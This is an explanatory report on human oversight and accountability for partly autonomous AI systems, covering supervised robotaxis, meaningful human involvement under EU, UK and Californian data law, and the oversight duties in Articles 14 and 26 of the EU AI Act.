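# Human oversight and operator accountability for partly autonomous AI systems

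## Partly autonomous systems and the people the law names

In September 2026 Uber and Wayve, a British developer of driving software, began offering rides in London in cars driven by software. A licensed private hire driver sits at the wheel and, as Uber (2026) put it, oversees the trip. If one of these cars injures somebody, someone must answer for it, and the candidates include the driver, Uber, Wayve and Ford, which built the car.

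The car is a partly autonomous system, one that selects and carries out some actions itself while a person keeps a defined role in its operation. Other examples are an airliner on autopilot, software that ranks job applicants for a recruiter, and an AI agent that writes and runs code until it reaches a step that needs permission. Laws on such systems rely heavily on human oversight, which means monitoring a system in use with the ability to disregard, override, reverse or stop what it does. They also have to assign accountability, the duty to explain and answer for conduct to someone who can impose consequences.

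There is no agreed threshold for calling a system "partly" autonomous. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets rules for AI according to risk, covers systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy" (European Commission, *Article 3*), but its definition gives no scale for measuring those levels. In practice, it helps to consider each function separately rather than the whole machine, since a car can steer and brake by itself while the passenger alone sets the destination. The division of work can also change during use. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) calls this variable autonomy, meaning that the user can take or give up control of some or all of the subsystems while the system is running.

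### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of the person's role mostly describe a human as in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. The term "loop" may come from control theory, where a system keeps measuring its own state and adjusting towards a target. According to Methnani and colleagues, a human in the loop influences every decision cycle. A human on the loop monitors the system and intervenes only when necessary, like one supervisor watching several assembly robots. When the human is out of the loop, the system acts alone, often because a person would react too slowly. Their example is driver assistance that overrides the controls to avoid a collision.

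The same person can pass through all three positions in under a minute. Suppose the vehicle described in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) is on a busy dual carriageway. The car proposes a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm it, so the driver is in the loop for that decision. Twenty seconds later, the car picks a new route around a traffic jam and takes it unless the driver objects, which puts the driver on the loop. Then a van pulls out and the car brakes before the driver has noticed the van, so the driver is out of the loop for that decision. Calling someone "the human in the loop" of a car is therefore incomplete without naming the decision.

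Writers use "in the loop" and "on the loop" inconsistently. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, apply "in the loop" to people who guide or correct a system's outputs in real time, and reserve "on the loop" for the supervision of low-risk systems. A London safety driver makes corrections in real time, and the risk is considerable, so the driver would probably be in the loop by their definition but is on the loop by that of Methnani and colleagues. A contract or policy that promises "a human in the loop" without defining it could mean either role.

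In *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, Engin (2025) objects to sorting systems into categories. She argues that systems drift from tool towards partner and should be placed on continuous scales of decision authority, process autonomy and accountability. That seems right as a description of how a deployment changes over the years. But Engin concedes that the three scales do not yet have validated measures, and a court deciding whether a payment could have gone out without a clerk's approval needs a yes-or-no answer.

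### Producing an output and correcting one

Baum and Laux replace the spatial metaphor with a yes-or-no question about causes, asking whether the process still delivers an output if the person contributes nothing. If it does not, the person's involvement is constitutive, which they compare to a gate that stops the process until someone opens it. If the output arrives anyway but the person could have prevented, changed or overridden it, the involvement is corrective, which they compare to a switch.

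The difference between requiring a human's approval and allowing a veto matters when the human fails to act. A widely used scale of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out in 2000, places the two just one level apart. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. If a bank clerk overseeing payments falls asleep, no payment leaves the bank at level 5, but every payment does at level 6, including the fraudulent ones.

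Neither position guarantees that the person is doing anything useful. When a clerk's sign-off is mandatory, their involvement is constitutive even if they click "approve" mechanically, so it can be worthless. When involvement is corrective, even an attentive supervisor makes no causal difference to a good output they let pass. Their value depends on whether they would have corrected a bad one.

Baum and Laux further divide corrective involvement by timing. It is synchronous when the person can step in before an output takes effect, and asynchronous when the person reviews logs later and adjusts the system's future behaviour. Anticipatory involvement means setting limits in advance and revising them with experience. The emergency brake in the example above acts too fast for synchronous correction, but a driver who can adjust its sensitivity, perhaps within a range fixed by law, still has anticipatory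 influence over it. Calling the driver "out of the loop" can therefore be accurate for the moment of braking but misleading about the whole arrangement. However, only synchronous correction can protect the cyclist already in front of the car.

A second dimension is where the person's judgement comes from. In what Baum and Laux call a complementary arrangement, the person could in principle reach the same judgement without the system. In a hybrid arrangement, the system has partly formed that judgement. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that its models have reshaped the clinician's sense of which patients are in danger. The clinician can still override an alert, but has partly learned how to judge risk from the same system they are supervising. This is awkward because a check is most useful when it is at least partly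 independent of what it checks.

Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a system's operations consciously and to intervene so as to substantially reduce AI-induced risks. They admit that "substantially" is hard to define precisely without an agreed standard of "safe enough". They hold that oversight is always corrective, and they read the duty in Article 14 of the AI Act that way. An overseer who also performs a necessary step in the process therefore has two roles, and the familiarity that comes with performing that step can erode the critical distance needed for oversight. Baum and Laux's main remedy is to have someone else, higher up or outside the daily work, review patterns across many decisions.

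The taxonomy classifies people by their causal role, which can differ from their legal role. The November 2023 edition of the UK government's *Code of Practice* for automated vehicle trials describes having a safety driver or safety operator ready and able to override the vehicle as a legal requirement. The government revised the code in June 2026 to simplify and clarify its safety driver requirements, according to the update history of *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019). The driver in such a trial is causally a switch, since the software would keep driving without one, but legally more like a gate, since the trip may not lawfully begin without one.

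### Four notions and one accident

Knowing a person's place in the process is not enough to decide whom to blame or sue. In a hypothetical accident, a supervised car turns left across a cycle lane and breaks a cyclist's wrist. The software had misjudged the cyclist's speed, the driver was reading a message, and the company running the service had the driver working an eleventh consecutive hour.

Causation is the least demanding of the four notions. The software's error contributed to the crash, the driver's failure to brake probably did, and the roster may have as well. The cyclist's choice of route that morning also contributed, but nobody would blame the cyclist for it. An inquiry starts by listing causes, but the list is usually too long to settle who should be held responsible.

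Moral responsibility, in the sense of deserving blame, ordinarily requires some knowledge of what was happening and some control over it. Software can cause a broken wrist without deserving blame for it. Whether the driver deserves blame depends partly on how much time there was to react. If the driver had four seconds to brake but was reading a message, that looks culpable. If the car swerved half a second before impact, even the most attentive driver would have hit the cyclist, and reading the message was a separate failing that made no difference to the outcome. The manager who wrote the roster might deserve more blame than the driver, or might not have known that long shifts dull attention, which would be its own kind of failing in a transport company.

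"Responsibility" also has a forward-looking sense, which is often confused with the backward-looking one. Methnani and colleagues use the word to mean acting beforehand to prevent harm. The *Code of Practice* uses it similarly when it always places responsibility for a safe trial on the trial's organisers. They have that responsibility before anything goes wrong, regardless of who later turns out to deserve the blame.

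Accountability is usually retrospective. Methnani and colleagues define it as being answerable for a system's actions and effects to a forum, which may be a court, a professional body, elected representatives, an independent auditor or the public. In the invented accident, the company might have to give the police the vehicle's data and explain the roster to the licensing authority even if nobody did anything blameworthy. Accountability can also begin before any harm occurs. When the London regulator approved the real service for one year and up to 15 vehicles, the chair of the city's elected transport committee said that members still had many questions about the safeguarding of passengers, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). Accountability requires records, because the company cannot explain the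 swerve to any forum if nobody can trace it to a software version, a setting or a person.

Liability is a legal consequence of harm or breach: compensation in civil law, punishment in criminal law. It can fall on someone who did nothing wrong, as when a statute makes an insurer pay regardless of fault. The person in the driving seat, meanwhile, may not be liable. Under section 47 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a "user-in-charge" commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives, subject to exceptions. A user-in-charge is someone in position to control a vehicle but not controlling it while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. The driver in the invented accident could not rely on this section, because a supervising driver is there to watch the road and because the section is not in force. Nordqvist (2026), in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides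 in London*, reports that the government plans to implement the Act's wider framework in the second half of 2027. Under the trialling code's own terms, compliance would not guarantee the company immunity either, though a failure to comply may count in legal proceedings.

### Who is who

The AI Act assigns most of its duties to organisations according to their role. The provider builds or commissions an AI system and then supplies it to others or brings it into use under its own name or trademark, whether or not anyone pays for it. The deployer uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity such as planning a holiday. When a supermarket chain buys software that ranks job applicants, the software firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system and uses it under its own name is both.

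The supermarket's hiring round also involves an overseer, the recruiter who reads the ranking and can set it aside, and an affected person, the applicant. None of the 68 definitions in the Commission's text of Article 3 covers either role, although Article 2 brings affected persons located in the Union within the Act's scope. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the amendments the EU adopted in July 2026 left the definitions of provider and deployer unchanged. The gap is not necessarily a flaw, because product law usually regulates those who make, sell and use a product in the course of business, and the AI Act follows that model. As a result, the Act deals with the overseer, on whose attention the safeguard depends, mainly through duties it places on somebody else.

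Article 3(8) of the AI Act defines "operator" as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor, whereas in ordinary speech the word means the person at the controls. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that an umbrella term lets the Act set common provisions for everyone in the supply chain while specific duties still differ by role. A wholesaler that imports the hiring software from Canada is therefore an operator even if it has never seen the software run, while the recruiter who works with it all day is not, because the recruiter uses it under the employer's authority. A dentist who practises alone and checks X-rays with a bought-in AI tool is both an operator, as a deployer, and the overseer. RTR's *Actors*, a guide from the Austrian regulator, does not count users and affected persons as operators.

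British vehicle law uses the word "operator" in at least three other ways, none of which matches the EU's. In the *Code of Practice*, a "safety operator" is an individual ready to take control, possibly from a remote location. Private hire law also licenses operators, and Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the London trips run under Uber's operator licence, with separate licences for the driver and the vehicle. Section 12 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows ministers to license a "no-user-in-charge operator" for journeys in which nobody in the vehicle needs to be in control. That operator, presumably a company in practice, must have good repute and sound finances, and take general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on the journey. So when a news report says that "the operator" of a London robotaxi failed to react, this may mean that an employee was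 inattentive or that a company breached its licence. These accusations require different evidence and have different consequences. Outside these statutes, "operator" can keep its plain meaning of the person or firm running a system, as long as the writer specifies which.

Three questions remain about any partly autonomous system. What must the person assigned to it be able to do in the time available and with the information on the screen? Who is accountable when it goes wrong, that person, the firm that runs the system, or the maker? What evidence supports the claim that someone was in control? A driving record may not be enough, because an attentive driver and a daydreaming one could leave identical records on an uneventful trip.

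## When a decision counts as made by a human

A self-employed baker asks a bank for a loan to buy an oven. Software scores the application below the cut-off, and a clerk presses "refuse". Whether the clerk or the software made that decision matters to the baker, because data protection law in the EU and the UK, and new privacy rules in California, give people extra rights over decisions in which no human was really involved.

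Suppose there are three possible clerks. The first sees the score but cannot open the baker's file. The second can open it but has never departed from a score. The third reads the files and departs from the score in 8% of cases. All three are gates in the causal sense, because the bank sends no refusal until the clerk clicks. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read the EU rule as requiring a human in that position. If a gate were enough, a bank could comply by paying someone to click without reviewing the file.

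### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the baker's refusal probably has a serious enough effect. The dispute would be about whether the refusal was based "solely" on automated processing.

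A solely automated decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, put their own view and contest the result. It must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

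Article 22 does not define human involvement. In 2018 the EU's data protection regulators issued guidelines requiring that involvement be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The British government had already interpreted "solely" in much the same way. In November 2017, peers proposed adding "meaningful" to the UK's data protection bill. Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection Bill [HL]* (2017) records the government's reply that the word was unnecessary because "token human involvement" would already fail the test.

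The largest known penalty under Article 22 concerned a simpler situation, in which the regulator found no human decision at all. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and for telling drivers too little about it. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection regulators. The authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has stopped the practices and appealed the fine. The case gives little guidance on how much a reviewer would have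 had to do.

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new Article 22 would list when solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it, which would help banks. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations with the other EU institutions were to follow (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). On 17 November, Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR changes as planned. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act were part of a separate law, so the 2018 wording of Article 22 still governs the baker's case.

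### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

Article 22 also left open which step in a process is "the decision". SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, gave a bank an unfavourable score for an applicant known in the case as OQ, and the bank refused the loan. When OQ asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weightings as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

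The EU Court of Justice rejected that position on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone made a decision, the bureau would not owe the applicant the explanation that automated decisions require. The bank would owe it, but might not know how the bureau had calculated the score. This reasoning is convincing when the bank buys the score from outside, but less so when it runs its own model, as the baker's bank does, because the organisation that must explain the method then also has it.

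After SCHUFA, having a person take the last step is no longer enough to show that a human made the decision. One credit refusal can contain two decisions, an automated one by the credit bureau and a human one by the bank. The Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it. A sensible threshold would be hard to set, because a lender could follow a score 95% of the time either out of habit or because its own checks kept leading to the same answer.

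### The British test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it was taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics, as in credit scoring.

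The new articles also reverse the default by letting a British bank make most significant decisions without human involvement, provided it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The general restriction still applies mainly to sensitive data. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement. Such regulations could settle a question that would otherwise depend on evidence about what the clerk did.

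Section 80 sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as "entirely automated" only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An opportunity is enough, even if nobody uses it. Under that wording, even the clerk who cannot see the file might count as human involvement, as long as the clerk can choose something other than refusal.

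In *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) says the critical question is whether a person can exercise real influence before the decision takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to change it. A person who accepts the system's output without meaningfully considering whether it was appropriate does not meet this test. Neither do the people who design or configure the scoring model, because they do their work long before anyone applies for the job.

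The ICO's evidence suggested that hiring software did more than support managers' decisions, although most of the employers it studied believed that support was its only role. In one of the regulator's case studies, a manager can see every candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked to reject those candidates and could have read their answers. It therefore assesses human involvement separately for each candidate, so only some of a manager's decisions may count as made by a human.

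That reading is demanding, and it is the regulator's view rather than a court's. The ICO's fuller guidance on automated decisions was still a consultation draft when the regulator published the recruitment report. Its separate audit advice, *Human review*, adds that reviewers need independence, along with knowledge, experience and authority.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee as concluding that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement or intervention. By Crick's account, the committee wants the reviewer to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds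 that the reviewer must also have permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

The independence requirement is hard to meet because a clerk who sees "score 412: refuse" before opening the file will probably read the file with that answer in mind. A bank could have the clerk form a view before seeing the score, but that would take longer and remove much of the saving that led the bank to buy the software.

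The committee's conclusion does not change the law. The committee also called for an AI Bill, and Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counted 20 formal recommendations, including a duty to tell people when a system that significantly affects them is in use. The government had two months to respond. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the committee, says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed without any commitments.

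### California's three conditions

American legislators have used many phrases for the same idea. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, an overview of US legislation, lists bills that call for "oversight", "meaningful review", "affirmative review" or a human "final" decision-maker. Few of these terms specify what a reviewer should do in practice.

California's privacy regulations are more specific. They took effect on 1 January 2026 and cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". For involvement to count, the reviewer must meet three conditions:

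- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

If the reviewer falls short on any of these and the decision is a significant one, such as refusing a loan or a job, the business must give notice before using the technology, answer requests for information about how it was used, and offer an opt-out. The opt-out requirement has exceptions, including one that applies if people can appeal to a qualified human who can overturn the decision. As of December 2026 the definition is law, but businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these duties.

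An earlier draft, from November 2024, also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. That would have brought California close to the SCHUFA ruling. The privacy agency dropped the wording in 2025, so a business can rely heavily on a score and stay outside the rules if its reviewer does the required work.

The three conditions don't apply to many ordinary bank loans. California's privacy statute exempts information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which protects customers who borrow for personal, family or household purposes. This is why the applicant in the example is a baker buying an oven for a business. If the same person wanted a loan for a family car, the bank could probably ignore the conditions.

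### The baker's refusal under each law

The result is the same under all three laws for the first clerk, who cannot see the file. The clerk has nothing to weigh the score against, and could only guess when to overrule it. EU regulators would almost certainly call the refusal solely automated, the ICO would find no meaningful involvement, and California's second condition would not be met. The consequences differ. In the EU, the refusal is unlawful unless the bank can rely on one of the exceptions, most likely necessity for a contract. A British bank may refuse the loan this way as long as it provides the safeguards and the score does not draw on sensitive data. A Californian bank would have to provide the notice, the access and either the opt-out or an appeal.

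The second clerk, who never departs from the score, is harder to classify. Under the 2018 EU guidelines, a decision is solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. A clerk who has never changed a result seems to fit that description, but the results don't show what the clerk did before agreeing. If the clerk opened the baker's file, checked the income figures against the tax return and agreed with the score, it would be odd to say that no human was involved.

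The ICO's wording could support either conclusion. This clerk "can" influence the decision, which favours the bank, but may apply the score without considering it, which counts against the bank. The statutory requirement to consider the extent of profiling also counts against the bank, because the score explains every outcome. California's text favours the bank most, because none of its conditions requires the reviewer ever to reach a different answer. But it requires actual review and analysis, so having access to the file without opening it would not be enough. Under all three laws, the result probably depends on whether the clerk read this file, and the bank may have no record of that.

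Relying on the third clerk is probably safe for the bank on most files, but the baker's refusal could be an exception. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications and the clerk departs from the score in 80 of them, all within a few points of the cut-off. If the baker's score was far below the cut-off and the clerk only skimmed the file, the ICO's red, amber and green example suggests the refusal was solely automated, whatever happened in those 80 cases. The EU and Californian texts also refer to "a decision" in the singular, which supports judging each decision separately, though neither text says this explicitly.

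The third case would be more complicated in the EU if the bank bought the score from a credit bureau. The clerk's careful reading may make the refusal a human decision while the bank still draws "strongly" on the score, which it follows 92% of the time. The baker could then have Article 22 rights against the bureau but not against the bank. It is unclear whether 92% counts as "strongly", particularly if the clerk's departures from the score are mostly refusals of people with good scores, so that low scores almost always lead to rejection. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but do not have to follow it. In California, the state's rules might not cover the bureau's score because of federal credit reporting law.

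The third case also has a drawback for the baker, who has fewer of these rights the more genuinely the clerk decides. A clerk who reads the file carefully and dislikes bakers has made a human decision, and the baker cannot use Article 22 to demand a second one. Other law may still help, including equality law and the general duty to process data fairly. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide from a London public-sector innovation body and a law firm, points out that many automated decisions outside Article 22 still carry human review and transparency obligations. Even so, the ICO says employers may choose between involving a human meaningfully and applying the safeguards for automated decisions. An organisation might reasonably prefer the second option, since it is easier to prove that it told people how to appeal than that its staff properly considered each case.

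### What an override rate can prove

The obvious evidence of whether a human is making the decisions is how often reviewers override the system. None of the three laws sets a minimum rate, and there are good reasons not to. The rate depends on how many mistakes the software makes, how well reviewers find them, and how often reviewers "correct" answers that were right.

Two clerks can have the same override rate and opposite effects on accuracy. Suppose each handles 1,000 applications and overrides the model on 80 of them, a rate of 8%. The first clerk's model gets 100 applications wrong. The clerk corrects 80 of these errors and overturns no correct results, leaving 20 errors. The second clerk's model is better and gets only 20 wrong, but the clerk corrects 2 of these errors and overturns 78 correct results, which raises the total to 96. Both clerks may well be "involved" in the legal sense,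 but the second clerk's applicants would be better off if the model decided alone.

An override rate of zero is also ambiguous, at least at first. If the software errs once in every 200 applications and the errors are independent, a perfectly attentive clerk has about a 37% chance of seeing no errors in the first 200 files. After 2,000 files the chance is roughly one in 23,000, and an unbroken record of agreement starts to suggest that the clerk is approving decisions without checking them. This inference depends on knowing the error rate, however. If the software errs once in 20,000 applications, an attentive clerk would normally have the same record.

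A bank usually does not know how many of its refusals are mistakes, because it learns which borrowers default but not whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A model that wrongly rejects many reliable applicants can therefore look accurate for years. If the bank never overrides the model, citing its accuracy is a weak defence unless the bank has tested the refusals in some other way, for instance by lending to a random sample of applicants just below the cut-off.

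Better evidence comes from what the reviewer does before clicking. Access logs show whether the clerk opened the baker's file and for how long. Workload also matters, since a clerk who reviews 200 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour shift without breaks has an average of two minutes and fifteen seconds for each. A short note of reasons helps, though clerks can learn to paste in the same sentence. The bank could also plant files with deliberately wrong scores and count how many the clerk catches, which measures attention more directly than an override rate. Experiments on reliance suggest that some of these results would be disappointing.

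The ICO also looked at which candidates managers read about, rather than calculating a rate. Employers could not consistently show how they prevented excessive reliance on the scores when they had many applications. Other European regulators will soon need to decide what they accept as proof that a human made the decision. The EDPB's coordinated enforcement action for 2027 will cover automated decisions in recruitment, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, a compliance vendor's analysis. An employer that has only a record of clicks will have trouble showing which clicks involved a decision.

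## The duty to oversee a running system under the EU AI Act

Data protection law gives the baker extra rights only if no human really made the decision. The EU AI Act deals instead with whether anyone can watch the software while it runs and stop it when it goes wrong. A bank may need someone to do this even if its clerks read every file carefully. A utility whose software helps run the water supply may need someone too, even though nobody has applied for anything.

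Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose the overseers, equip them and, in some cases, stop using the system.

Suppose a city's ambulance service buys software that listens to emergency calls and gives each one a priority. Urgent calls get an ambulance straight away, and for the others a nurse phones the caller back. A supervisor in the control room can change any priority. The software company is the provider, the ambulance service is the deployer and the supervisor is the overseer.

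### A human reviewer does not change the risk class

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law covers and requires an outside body to assess before sale, as with many medical devices. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and the sorting of emergency calls.

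Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), having a person check a system's output does not affect its classification under Annex III. Classification at this stage depends only on whether the system's intended purpose includes a listed use, and human involvement cannot change that purpose. A provider therefore cannot make a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

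Article 22 of the GDPR works in nearly the opposite way. If a clerk reads the file and decides independently, the refusal of credit may fall outside that article. Under the AI Act, the credit-scoring software remains high-risk even when a clerk does this, and the bank must therefore have someone oversee it.

The Commission's reading seems right because providers could otherwise escape the oversight rules by promising human review. A provider has to classify the software before selling it, when it cannot know how careful the bank's clerks will be. The reading does put some well-supervised tools in the same class as badly supervised ones, even though a score that a careful clerk checks probably does less damage than one nobody checks.

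The baker's own case is less clear. Annex III covers software that assesses the creditworthiness of natural persons, and the Commission counts sole traders as natural persons. In one of its examples, however, the Commission concludes that software does not evaluate a natural person when it scores the owner of an unincorporated business using only business data. So a bank's system might fall outside Annex III if it uses only the bakery's accounts, but it probably falls within Annex III if it also uses the baker's personal debts. It is hard to say whether Annex III covers a system that scores a baker who runs the shop and the household from one account.

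Human involvement can matter when a provider claims an exemption. Under Article 6(3), an Annex III system escapes the high-risk class if it meets any one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review
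- it performs a task that is preparatory to an assessment

The Commission reads all four grounds for exemption narrowly. Software that scans visa files, converts them to text and marks exact duplicates could be exempt. It could not be exempt if it also labelled documents as "useful" or "less useful", because the labels would influence how the official reads the file. Software that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions may be preparatory, but software that recommends an outcome is not, even if the officer always takes the final decision.

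Only the third condition mentions human review, and the Commission explains what makes that review "proper". It should be meaningful and comprehensive, and the reviewer should weigh the software's finding together with the material behind the original assessment. The software should also explain any discrepancy it flags. This standard resembles the ICO's test of meaningful involvement but applies much more narrowly, because it only helps to exempt software that checks decisions people have already made.

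A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption. This excludes most software that ranks job applicants, because it evaluates personal characteristics from personal data. The Commission would also assess linked components as a whole, including AI agents that work together, so that a provider cannot split a high-risk system into parts that look harmless. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

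The guidelines are still a draft, which the Commission published on 19 May 2026 and opened for comments until 23 July. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reported that adoption was due by the end of the year, but no final version appears to have come out by early December. The final text will not be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The draft does not explain how to comply with Article 14. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers.

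### The postponed dates

As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies. The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. That regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), so companies could not be certain of the delay until six days before the original start date.

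The *Digital Omnibus on AI* regulation (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) sets 2 December 2027 as the date for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late.

If a system is already on the market or in service before the date that applies to it, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly. A private recruiter could therefore keep using a 2026 hiring tool for years if the tool hardly changes, though software usually does change. Systems intended for public authorities have a fixed deadline of 2 August 2030. If the ambulance service is a public body and the software is in use by November 2027, callers may have to wait until that 2030 deadline for the protection of Article 14.

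Article 14 will never apply directly to some machines. Annex I lists the EU's product laws in two parts, and for products in Section B the AI Act's requirements apply only through the law on that product. Section B included cars and aircraft from the start. The Omnibus added machinery, and the Commission must now write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. A factory robot with an AI safety component should then be subject to a comparable oversight duty under machinery law.

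### What the provider must build

Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design a high-risk system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.

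Oversight matters particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. If the emergency software misses strokes because its training data contained too few of them, the provider should fix the data, not just tell supervisors to watch for strokes.

Article 14 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, but it gives no scale for judging this. Software that only suggests a priority to a call-taker would need less oversight than software that sends the ambulance itself, and a control room that handles car crashes would need more than a helpline for repeat prescriptions.

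Article 14 provides for two kinds of oversight measure. The provider builds some into the system where technically feasible, such as a button that holds a call. The deployer carries out others, such as putting a second supervisor on duty on New Year's Eve. The provider has to identify both kinds before the system goes on the market or into service, so it can't leave the customer to work out how to oversee the software. However, the article allows "either one or both" kinds, so a provider could try to meet the duty largely with instructions to the customer, which would be cheaper than redesigning the product.

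Paragraph 4 lists five things the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what the system produces
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
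- intervene in its operation or interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

These are abilities, so a provider can comply fully even if a customer's supervisor never changes a priority. The wording on automation bias is especially modest, since the overseer only has to be able to "remain aware" of the tendency. A supervisor who is aware of it may still accept the software's answer at four in the morning.

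The fourth ability combines several different actions, which the Act does not define. In the ordinary sense of the words, the supervisor disregards an output by sending an ambulance based on the call itself, whatever the screen shows. They override it by changing "nurse" to "urgent" before anything happens. They reverse it by pulling the call back out of the nurse's queue. Reversal is the weakest of these when harm builds up quickly, because a supervisor can recall an ambulance sent to a sprained ankle but cannot undo the forty minutes a heart attack patient spent waiting for a phone call.

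Switching off the software is safe only if something else takes over the calls. In the control room, a safe state might mean that every call goes to a human call-taker, or that the system treats every call as urgent until it is working again. The second option is safe only for an hour or so, because the city would then run out of ambulances. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), partly addresses this in a non-binding guideline on Article 14, which recommends that every system have a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a business continuity plan so that the underlying service can recover.

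### Two people for a face match

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as identifying a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as the face scan that unlocks a phone.

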